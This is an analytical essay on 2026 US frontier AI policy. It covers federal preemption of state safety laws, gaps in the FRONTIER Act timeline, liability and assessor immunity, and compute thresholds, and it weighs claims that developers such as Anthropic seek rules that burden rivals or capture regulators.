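Google and Meta have been closer to OpenAI than to Anthropic on this question. In its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Meta has funded political groups that support AI-friendly state candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed SB 1047, has also campaigned for a single national framework. A uniform rule would benefit its investments in larger AI companies as well as its start-ups.

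### One national rule, and when it would start

For catastrophic risk, warnings about a patchwork of state laws overstate the problem, because the three existing laws are so alike that a company could follow the strictest version of each duty everywhere. Supporters of a single rule usually argue that a model built in one state reaches users in all fifty. When Obernolte's office released the June draft, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws could cause the country to fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

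Bullock makes a better argument, that states lack the capacity to regulate AI developers well. Illinois requires outside audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, which encourages them to shop for lenient ones, a practice that worries Anthropic. California has a similar weakness. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

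The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for frameworks and refuse licences to lenient assessors. It also has decades of experience in writing technical regulations. Bullock adds that the federal government would probably have to handle serious dangers from AI anyway, and that it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months. This is a good reason for Congress to begin soon, but it does not require Congress to override state laws at the same time.

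#### The gap before federal duties begin

The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes it possible to work out how long a gap might last. Suppose the bill had become law on 1 January 2027:

| Date | What would begin |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
| By 30 June 2027 | Officials issue rules for frameworks and assessors, and open a channel for incident reports |
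| By 1 January 2028 | Large developers publish federal safety frameworks and engage compliance auditors |
| One year after the first suitable assessor gets a licence | The largest developers engage assessors to judge whether their safeguards are adequate |

If the first assessor got its licence on 1 January 2028, the largest developers would have until the start of 2029 to hire an assessor, and the first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029.

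The official summary does not specify when the bill would override the state laws. If that happened on the day the bill became law, California and New York could not enforce their framework duties during 2027, and no federal framework duty would have replaced them. Companies would probably leave their frameworks online, but for that year nobody could fine them under the state laws for not following those frameworks.

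Incident reporting could lapse for up to six months. The bill would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours through a federal channel, but officials would have 180 days to set up that channel. If someone stole a model's weights in March 2027, the developer might have nowhere to send the required report. Only an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury would clearly have to be reported to law enforcement, within 24 hours.

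Preemption would create no gap in audits, because Illinois's own audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as the federal one in this example. The largest developers would eventually face a stricter audit than Illinois requires, because assessors would judge whether their safeguards were good enough as well as whether they had kept their promises.

These dates assume that officials meet their deadlines, but the long delay in defining a reportable cyberattack suggests they may not. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

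Congress could fix this fairly easily by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applied. Companies would have to follow both state and federal law for a while, but they would never face two versions of the same duty. A developer that wants better safety as well as uniform rules should have little reason to object.

#### The years after

The June draft's federal duties and its freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years. This was a further problem, because setting up the federal system would have taken much of that time, and Congress could later have renewed the freeze without renewing the duties. An expiry date does require Congress to look again at a fast-changing technology, and Houchin praised the draft for keeping Congress engaged.

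Bullock worries most about losing the laws that state legislatures would otherwise have passed from 2027 to 2029. The California, New York and Illinois laws were meant as foundations, and stricter laws could become politically possible as the risks grow more obvious. A freeze would have stopped the states from responding in years when many developers expect dramatic progress.

The July bill would narrow this problem but make it last longer. States could still regulate how people use AI, and perhaps aspects of development unrelated to audits or reports. But the official summary gives no date on which states could again legislate on the subjects the bill covers.

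### Who pays when something goes wrong

After a disaster, the government may fine a company for breaking a safety law, and victims may sue it under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm caused by carelessness or a defective product. State courts decide most tort cases, so a federal law that limits state power could also limit these claims.

The White House framework would stop states from penalising developers for what third parties do illegally with their models. If a criminal used a model to design a pathogen that killed 60 people, a state could prosecute the criminal but could not punish the developer for the criminal's conduct. The victims' families might still be able to sue the developer for its own carelessness, because compensation is not usually a penalty, but this is less clear. If the restriction were read broadly enough to block such lawsuits, it would protect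 companies in the cases of misuse they warn about.

Amodei takes nearly the opposite position. He wants developers to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and courts to divide responsibility according to fault. Obeying an AI safety law would not protect a company from such a claim. In the pathogen example, the families could argue that the developer should have done more, even if it had passed every required test. Safety laws go out of date, and if compliance were a complete defense, a company would have little legal reason to deal with a danger the law had missed.

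He also rejects the view that liability could replace regulation, partly because the compensation due after a catastrophe could exceed what a company owns. OpenAI's blueprint relies more on lawsuits because it gives CAISI no power to block a release.

The FRONTIER Act preserves state laws of general application, which would ordinarily include tort law. But it gives licensed assessors a broad immunity that it does not give developers. If a model caused a catastrophe after an assessor had examined it, victims could sue the assessor only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in an AI-aided cyberattack could not sue the assessor.

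The immunity has a practical reason, which is that a small nonprofit could not insure itself against a disaster that killed thousands, and without protection the most capable evaluators might refuse the work. But a careless assessor would have less to fear. The main thing keeping it honest would have to be the threat of losing its licence, and that depends on a federal office that does not yet exist.

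### Money in the 2026 elections

The disagreement over preemption also reached election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group that favours a single national framework, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave personally. The group opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as one of its first targets, which suggests that it wanted legislators elsewhere to notice.

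Anthropic funded the other side, announcing a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes preemption without a strong federal standard. The ratio between the two sides' opening commitments was about five to one, but this does not measure what either side went on to spend.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helped found Public First, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. In that role, he called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. His objection should be judged on its merits, as should Brockman's case for a national rule, but legislators should know that frontier developers or their executives have helped pay for campaigns on both sides.

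## The argument that large developers design rules to burden rivals

A company can campaign for regulation and still profit from it if the rules hurt its competitors more than they hurt the company. Critics have made this charge against several frontier developers, and in 2026 mostly against Anthropic. The argument has four premises:

1. A safety rule has fixed costs, which are about the same for a company of any size.
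2. Fixed costs weigh more on small companies and on those that enter the market later.
3. The company that proposed the rule gains when its rivals are weaker.
4. The rule does not protect the public enough to justify the loss of competition.

If all four are true, legislators should reject the rule. The first three explain why a company might want it, but only the fourth makes it a bad rule. A legislator who thinks a rule would prevent a pandemic can accept that it also benefits Anthropic and still vote for it.

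The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave the third premise its standard form in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that tries to ruin its competitors by cutting prices loses money at once and has to hope it can recover it later. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, because competitors respond by selling less or charging more even if they stay in business. The strategy can be profitable even if the company's own costs rise, as long as the price it can charge rises by more.

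For example, in an American court case, a small coal mining company accused the miners' union and the large mining companies of agreeing on high wages for the whole industry. The same wage would have raised the small mines' costs much more, because they relied on labour while the large mines had machines.

### A worked example

Suppose a law makes every AI developer write a safety framework, pay for two outside evaluations a year and employ a few people to handle the paperwork. In this invented example, complying costs each developer $5 million a year.

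| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $50 billion |
| Cost of compliance | $5 million | $5 million |
| Share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |

The burden is a thousand times heavier for the small developer relative to its revenue, and would eliminate a profit of 10 percent.

Whether the large developer gains from the law depends on how many other large developers there are. Suppose the small developer closes and all its customers move to the large one, which keeps 20 percent of their revenue as profit. The large developer earns an extra $10 million and pays $5 million for compliance, for a net gain of $5 million. But if five equally large developers split the customers evenly, each earns an extra $2 million and still pays $5 million. Three small developers of that size would have to close before any of the five made money from the law.

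Frontier AI is closer to the second case, which weakens the third premise. But the sums leave out any rise in prices and treat all small companies alike. A large developer may worry about only the one start-up that would have grown into a serious competitor, and keeping it out could be worth far more than $10 million.

Some costs of regulation can also grow with a company's size. Anthropic recommends that fines increase with worldwide revenue, so a violation would cost a large developer more than a small one.

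### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how a rule can attract both moral and commercial supporters. Some places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban for religious reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers gave them money or other help. Economists now call such a pairing "bootleggers and Baptists".

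California's SB 53 looks like an example. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large coalition of civil society groups, unions and AI safety groups supported the bill, as did Anthropic. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The law would therefore add little to Anthropic's costs and more to those of a competitor that had been doing less.

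But SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on developers with large revenues, so that competitor would have to be a large one. Making a large, careless developer do what careful ones already do is also the purpose of a safety law. Either a commercial or a public-interest motive would lead a company to support this rule, so Yandle's idea doesn't help distinguish them. It is more useful for examining details that help the company without helping the public, such as the level of a compute threshold.

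### The dispute over 10^25 operations

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 applies to a developer only if it crosses the line of 10^25 operations and also meets the revenue or spending test. The $50 million company in the example would therefore be exempt however much computing power it used, unless it spent more than a billion dollars a year of investors' money on research.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches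 Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

The draft partly supports Sacks. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, or has started to. That definition has no revenue test, though the draft sets one elsewhere at $500 million. In Rijo's summary, the requirements to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay outside experts would fall on the biggest laboratories. Sacks was therefore right that the definition could reach start-ups, but he had a weaker case that the main requirements would.

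Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft a "translation" of the company's framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, the framework leaves small developers out altogether, whereas the draft gives them a legal category to which Congress could later attach more duties. The Great American AI Act avoided this because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a company had to pass a revenue threshold to count even as an ordinary frontier developer under that draft. Anthropic could have answered much of Sacks's objection by adopting a similar threshold.

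Start-ups have a better reason to worry about how the draft treats fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The draft counts the operations used in both the original training and any later fine-tuning. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and fine-tunes it slightly to read medical records. The total is above the threshold, although the start-up did almost none of the training. A court might decide that the start-up had not "trained" a frontier model, but a small company would have to pay a lawyer to find out. Counting only the operations that a developer carries out itself would remove the doubt.

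Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which he associated with roughly 10²⁷ operations, and argued that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a very different account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates were typically too high. If so, some of the best models in the world took less than ten times 10^25 operations.

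Kaplan's statement also suggests a reason for the lower threshold that is unrelated to start-ups. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws. The laws would still apply to Anthropic if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But a company that wanted rules that didn't cover its own models would have left the threshold alone, and Anthropic proposed to lower it tenfold. This is evidence against the rival-burdening theory, although it relies on an Anthropic executive's word about figures that the company doesn't publish for each model.

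The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, so Anthropic did not invent that threshold.

### How a fixed line ages

Legislators use a compute threshold as a proxy for how dangerous a model is, which they cannot easily measure. The relation between compute and danger changes as developers find better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations after t years.

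| When a developer trains the model | Operations needed for the same ability | Above the 10^26 line? | Above the 10^25 line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Just over 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

Within two years, a model that the state laws cover today would take too few operations to meet either threshold, though it would be just as dangerous. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations offsets only about 15 months of efficiency gains. Even if Sacks is right that the leading models took 10^27 operations, a developer could match them with fewer than 10^25 in a little over two and a half years. These results depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of how fast efficiency improves. If it improved only threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would still take 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, just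 above the lower threshold.

As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above any fixed compute threshold. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million. At the same cost per operation, 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million. If the price halved every two years (a hypothetical rate), they would cost $5 million after two years and $2.5 million after four, which many start-ups could pay. Sacks's prediction about most of Silicon Valley, which he qualified with "eventually", is therefore much more plausible for 2030 than for 2026.

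But his conclusion doesn't follow as easily, because the start-ups that cross the line later will also have better methods. After two years of sixfold annual gains, 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10^26 today. After four years the equivalent would be 1.3 × 10^28, well beyond Sacks's figure for the current frontier. A start-up with $2.5 million to spend could then have a model more capable than any that now worries the White House.

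Whether the law should cover that start-up depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger depends only on the model's abilities, one that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026, whatever the size of the company. But if defences such as vaccines and software repairs improve along with the models, an ability that was dangerous in 2026 may be routine by 2030, and a rule written for the frontier would burden companies far behind it. The first view seems more plausible for biological weapons, since people can't update their bodies as they update software. The second is stronger for cyberattacks.

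Anthropic acknowledges that the number of computing operations needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capabilities. It also proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. A capability threshold would stay useful much longer, but it would bring back part of the fixed cost, because a small developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law applied. Officials could reduce that cost by offering a cheap first test and requiring the full set only from companies whose models scored high on it.

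### A rulebook that smaller laboratories cannot read

Rules can also hurt small companies by changing what customers want to buy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) looks at the confidential framework under which the government reviews new models. A person familiar with the process told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Smaller and open-source laboratories worried that the framework would entrench closed models that customers would see as government-approved.

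Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit their models for review. A hospital choosing between two equally good models might well prefer the one that federal officials had examined. The maker of the other model would then lose the sale even though it had broken no rule and paid no compliance costs.

The same exclusion could help smaller companies. Large developers that take part reportedly have to limit their own employees' access to a model while the government reviews it, whereas a competitor outside the framework can release its model as soon as it is ready. Nolan reports both possibilities, but the accounts rely on unnamed sources rather than sales figures. Being left out is an advantage if customers don't care about the review, but it could lose a company major sales if large buyers start to require it.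 OpenAI's proposed ban on federal use of unevaluated frontier systems would make the federal government one such buyer.

This episode is fairly weak evidence that large developers design rules to burden their rivals. Officials wrote the framework, although some large developers commented on a draft. The smaller laboratories have a stronger complaint about the secrecy, because a company that doesn't know the criteria has to guess at them while others can prepare months ahead.

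### When rivals agree to slow down

Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of AI progress. Lawyers would call it a cartel if the leading companies in almost any other industry agreed to improve their products more slowly. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts have been unsympathetic to companies that defend such agreements on grounds of public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that the law does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful.

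A more awkward precedent comes from the car industry. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on exhaust pollution, which the public thought was making cars cleaner, to delay equipment that would have reduced that pollution. The companies settled the case without a trial.

Companies are much freer to ask for a law than to make a private agreement. In the coal case, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court confirmed that competitors may lobby the government together even if they intend to harm other companies. Five frontier developers could therefore lawfully ask Congress to slow down the whole industry, including start-ups, but they would take a serious legal risk by privately agreeing to slow only themselves. Anyone worried about small companies would want the reverse, because the private agreement would not restrict start-ups.

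Some officials have talked as if the risk did not exist. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Sacks answered Amodei's September essay by telling developers to go ahead and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies were responsible for making AI safe, and the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration would like the private sector to run any slowdown. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks also thought the fears were "becoming a panic", so he may not have expected any developer to go ahead.

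An official's encouragement does not exempt developers from competition law. Even if the administration decided not to prosecute, state attorneys general and private companies could bring their own cases, and a private company that wins can collect three times its losses. Saunders writes that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the laboratories asked for. But the bill protects nobody until it becomes law, so developers who want to coordinate still have good reason to want Congress involved.

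A joint slowdown would not necessarily hurt smaller rivals. If only the leading developers slowed, the others would have time to catch up. An industry-wide limit would be more suspicious, because it could keep the companies in their current order. It would also save the leaders money, since each could spend less on its next model without losing customers to the others.

Those savings would leave the public with weaker products, but might also make it safer. An exemption would be easier to justify if it covered only agreements about named dangers, let smaller companies join on the same terms, and required a public agency to approve each agreement. It should not let the companies discuss prices. An expiry date would also help, because the carmakers' arrangement lasted more than a decade before the government challenged it.

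### Exemptions, and lobbying in the other direction

Defenders of frontier safety laws respond to the second premise by saying that nearly all of these laws exempt small companies from the expensive duties. While SB 53 was before the California legislature, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to the compute threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and the highest would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

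These exemptions remove most of the burden in the worked example. The $50 million developer would pay little or nothing. A company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would pay 1 percent of that revenue, which is unlikely to drive it out of business.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) counts security and evaluation spending toward the total that moves a company into a higher tier. A developer close to a threshold could therefore cross it by hiring more safety testers. Few companies will be close enough for this to matter, since the thresholds are a billion dollars or more, but Congress could easily leave safety spending out of the total.

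The greater difficulty is that an exemption protects competition by giving up some safety. A small developer with an efficient method and a dangerous model would escape the main duties, and falling training costs will make such developers more common. Changing who pays would avoid some of this trade-off. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, though it doesn't specify how companies should divide the bill. Suppose the two developers in the example needed $10 million of evaluations and other compliance work between them and contributed in proportion to revenue. The small one would pay about $10,000 and the large one would pay the rest. Because the small company's cost would depend on its revenue, legislators could apply the rules to it without ruining it.

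Another reply is that most of the companies accused of wanting burdensome rules spend money opposing them. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). If safety laws reliably helped large developers get rid of small ones, more large developers would presumably spend money supporting those laws.

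This is a strong reply to the claim that the whole industry is using safety to shut out competitors. It doesn't answer the charge against Anthropic, which gave its $20 million to the side that favours regulation. Lobbying for fewer rules in general is also weak evidence about any particular rule, because a company can oppose most burdensome rules and still support one that falls mainly on its rivals.

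The best evidence about Anthropic is the text of its draft bill, which safety advocates attacked for nearly the opposite reason from Sacks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill set no standards for outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. He cites Charlie Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself because the executive branch had already targeted it. Cimino replied that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and promised to revise the wording on state laws.

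Hashim's explanation fits these provisions better than the theory that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals. Limits on the government's power to block a model would protect Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic. Small companies could also afford cheap evaluations more easily than rigorous ones, so a developer that wanted to price start-ups out of the market would have done better to demand strict licensing. However, the weakness of the evaluations makes the fourth premise more plausible, because even a cheap audit is poor value for the public if it seldom finds anything.

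## Regulatory capture: how it is defined, measured and limited

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. It can result in a law that keeps small companies out of a market, or in one too weak to change anything. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains that a company has a great deal at stake in a law about its industry, while each voter has very little. The company therefore hires lobbyists, and most voters never read the bill.

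Stigler described a tendency, which is little help in judging a particular law because almost any law will suit somebody in the industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss gave a stricter definition, under which capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, draw on Carpenter's work and count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers produced it.

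| | Industry influence produced the outcome | Something else produced it |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome harms the public | Capture | Ordinary policy failure |
| The outcome serves the public | Useful advice | Good policy |

Influence alone is not capture. If a developer persuaded Congress to require rigorous safety tests and the tests prevented a disaster, the developer would have given useful advice, even if it also made money from the law. Legislators can also write a bad law without industry influence.

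### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter sets a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture. Anyone who alleges it should first say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could contradict, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry worked for that change in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

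The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 meet the last requirement fairly well, since companies asked for changes and Senator Wiener made many of them. The first requirement is much harder to meet. People will disagree about whether removing the Frontier Model Division hurt or helped the public, depending on whether they expected it to become a competent regulator or to give bad guidance. AI policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts differed on the others, which included innovation, privacy and legal certainty.

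Dickinson's main example of capture is a 2018 California privacy law. Legislators rushed it through to head off a privacy ballot initiative funded by a property developer. They relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the requirements. The case is unusually informative because the initiative shows what voters might otherwise have chosen. But Dickinson has better evidence of influence than of harm to the public, since he does not argue that the initiative would have made good policy and accepts that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights.

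Microsoft's approach to facial recognition resembled what frontier developers do now. In December 2018 it published a list of rules it wanted for the technology, including independent testing and human review of important decisions. When legislators in Washington State considered a bill on the subject, Microsoft tried to remove a ban from consideration. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a legal halt to the technology until it met strict conditions. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* describes this as an apparent case of capture. Under the two-part definition, it was capture only if a halt would have served the public better, and the two sides disagreed about that.

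Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. In strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation. In weak capture, the industry has made the regulation less useful, but it is still worth having. Legislators should repeal a strongly captured rule and repair a weakly captured one. Even if Dickinson is right about California's privacy law, the law looks like a case of weak capture, because it gave people new rights.

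### Money, information and culture

An industry can appeal to an official's material interests through campaign donations, gifts or the prospect of a well-paid job. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. After helping to found the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

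A developer can use information to mislead an honest official who wants nothing from the company. It can withhold details of its training data, publicise only the best uses of its models, or promote a measure of safety that misses the main danger. It can also send an agency more material than its staff have time to read. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing a strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

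Cultural capture works through shared assumptions, friendships and admiration. The legal scholar James Kwak used the idea to explain why American financial regulators were so sympathetic to banks before the 2008 crisis. In AI, the experts described politicians who wanted to be close to a "cool tech CEO" and executives who dismissed outside critics as out of date. This kind of influence is very hard to prohibit because it doesn't require gifts or false statements. Many of the experts thought measures against it would largely fail.

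The three kinds of capture often occur together, since an official who hopes to work for a company may also find its evidence unusually convincing. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because a ban on gifts does not help when an official sincerely trusts a misleading benchmark.

Companies can also influence people officials rely on, such as academics, journalists and auditors. Wei and colleagues count this as capture only if those people then sway policy against the public interest.

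### What experts feared in 2024

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in American universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups. The sample also included one current and one former congressional staffer, three people from European civil society and one from Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

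| Channel | Interviews that named it | An example the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting a company's own safety policy as the default for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research or supplying its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about a model or its training data |
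| Status | 7 | Treating company engineers as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information. The counts show what the experts worried about, not how often companies used each method or how well it worked. The list may also have reminded the experts of channels they would not otherwise have thought of. Interviews were still a reasonable choice because most lobbying happens in private and leaves researchers little to count.

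Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had.

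One expert worried that companies would persuade legislators to shift legal duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, use game theory to show how such a rule could reduce safety. In their analysis, one company (the developer) builds a base model and another (the adapter) tailors it to a particular use. If the law sets a badly designed minimum for safety spending, the developer can rely on the adapter's legal duty and do less itself. In an example with invented numbers, the developer would have done 6 units of safety work and the adapter 2. If the law makes the adapter do 4 and the developer cuts back to 3, the total falls from 8 to 7. They also find that better designed rules can improve safety and leave both companies better off, so the result is not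 an argument against regulation in general.

The interviews describe early 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. One expert thought that because developers had not yet made a commercial success of AI, they were not trying to use regulation to keep out competitors. That reason no longer applies to companies with enough revenue to come under the state laws. None of the experts thought companies were then trying to capture policy through the structure of a regulator. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each published detailed designs for a regulator. The companies may be sincere, but anyone repeating the interviews would need to ask about these designs.

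### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months, discussed news stories, and read research on influence by the tobacco, oil and drug industries. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining of unfair treatment.

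The researchers then applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from articles that members of the group had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of four events between late 2023 and early 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people separately marked the mechanisms in each article, then settled their differences together.

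They recorded 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The two most common categories were attempts to shape knowledge or public debate, and what the researchers call "elusion of law", meaning breaking or stretching existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright or labour. In 49 articles they also found arguments justifying the conduct. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest and then to competitiveness (12).

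These figures are good evidence that journalists have reported a wide range of tactics, but much weaker evidence of how often companies use each one, as the difference between the two groups of articles shows. The researchers found lobbying in 40 percent of the articles they collected themselves, but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. For people moving between government and company jobs, the figures were 24 and 5 percent. The higher figures are unsurprising because the researchers had deliberately collected articles about regulation and the industry's way of framing it.

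The Reuters figures have a different problem, because counts of news reports tend to understate quiet methods and overstate public ones. Experts named advocacy in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, yet lobbying hardly appears in the Reuters sample. A copyright lawsuit produces public documents and a headline, but a dinner with a senator usually produces neither.

Deciding what counts as capture also took a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Settling differences through discussion is a legitimate method, but another team might have reached a total far from 249.

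The list is also broader than the strict definition. A company that breaks copyright law to train a model may have done something wrong without changing any policy. This becomes capture only if the company then gets officials to rewrite the law or stop enforcing it in a way that harms the public.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They did not try to measure the extent or causes of capture, and according to a statement in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. It may be one, but the articles cannot establish that. A stronger study would examine an agency's decisions rather than articles. It would cover every decision over several years, record what companies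 had asked for each time, and count how often the agency agreed and how often it refused.

### Why AI may be easy to capture, and by whom

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* that the field has enormous potential for capture and that few writers have examined the danger in detail. Dickinson cites him for three features that make high-technology industries vulnerable. First, the technology changes quickly, so officials have to revise their rules often, which gives companies repeated chances to influence them. Second, companies know much more about the technology than regulators do, so officials depend on their advice. Third, a few companies hold most of the resources, which makes it easy for them to organise.

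Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave new technologies to general laws on matters such as fraud, contracts and negligence, which judges can adapt case by case. This would give companies fewer new rules to influence, but it would also produce the absence of AI regulation that worried most of Wei and colleagues' experts. The risk of capture is a reason to compare a proposed law with the alternatives, including having no law, which an industry may also lobby for.

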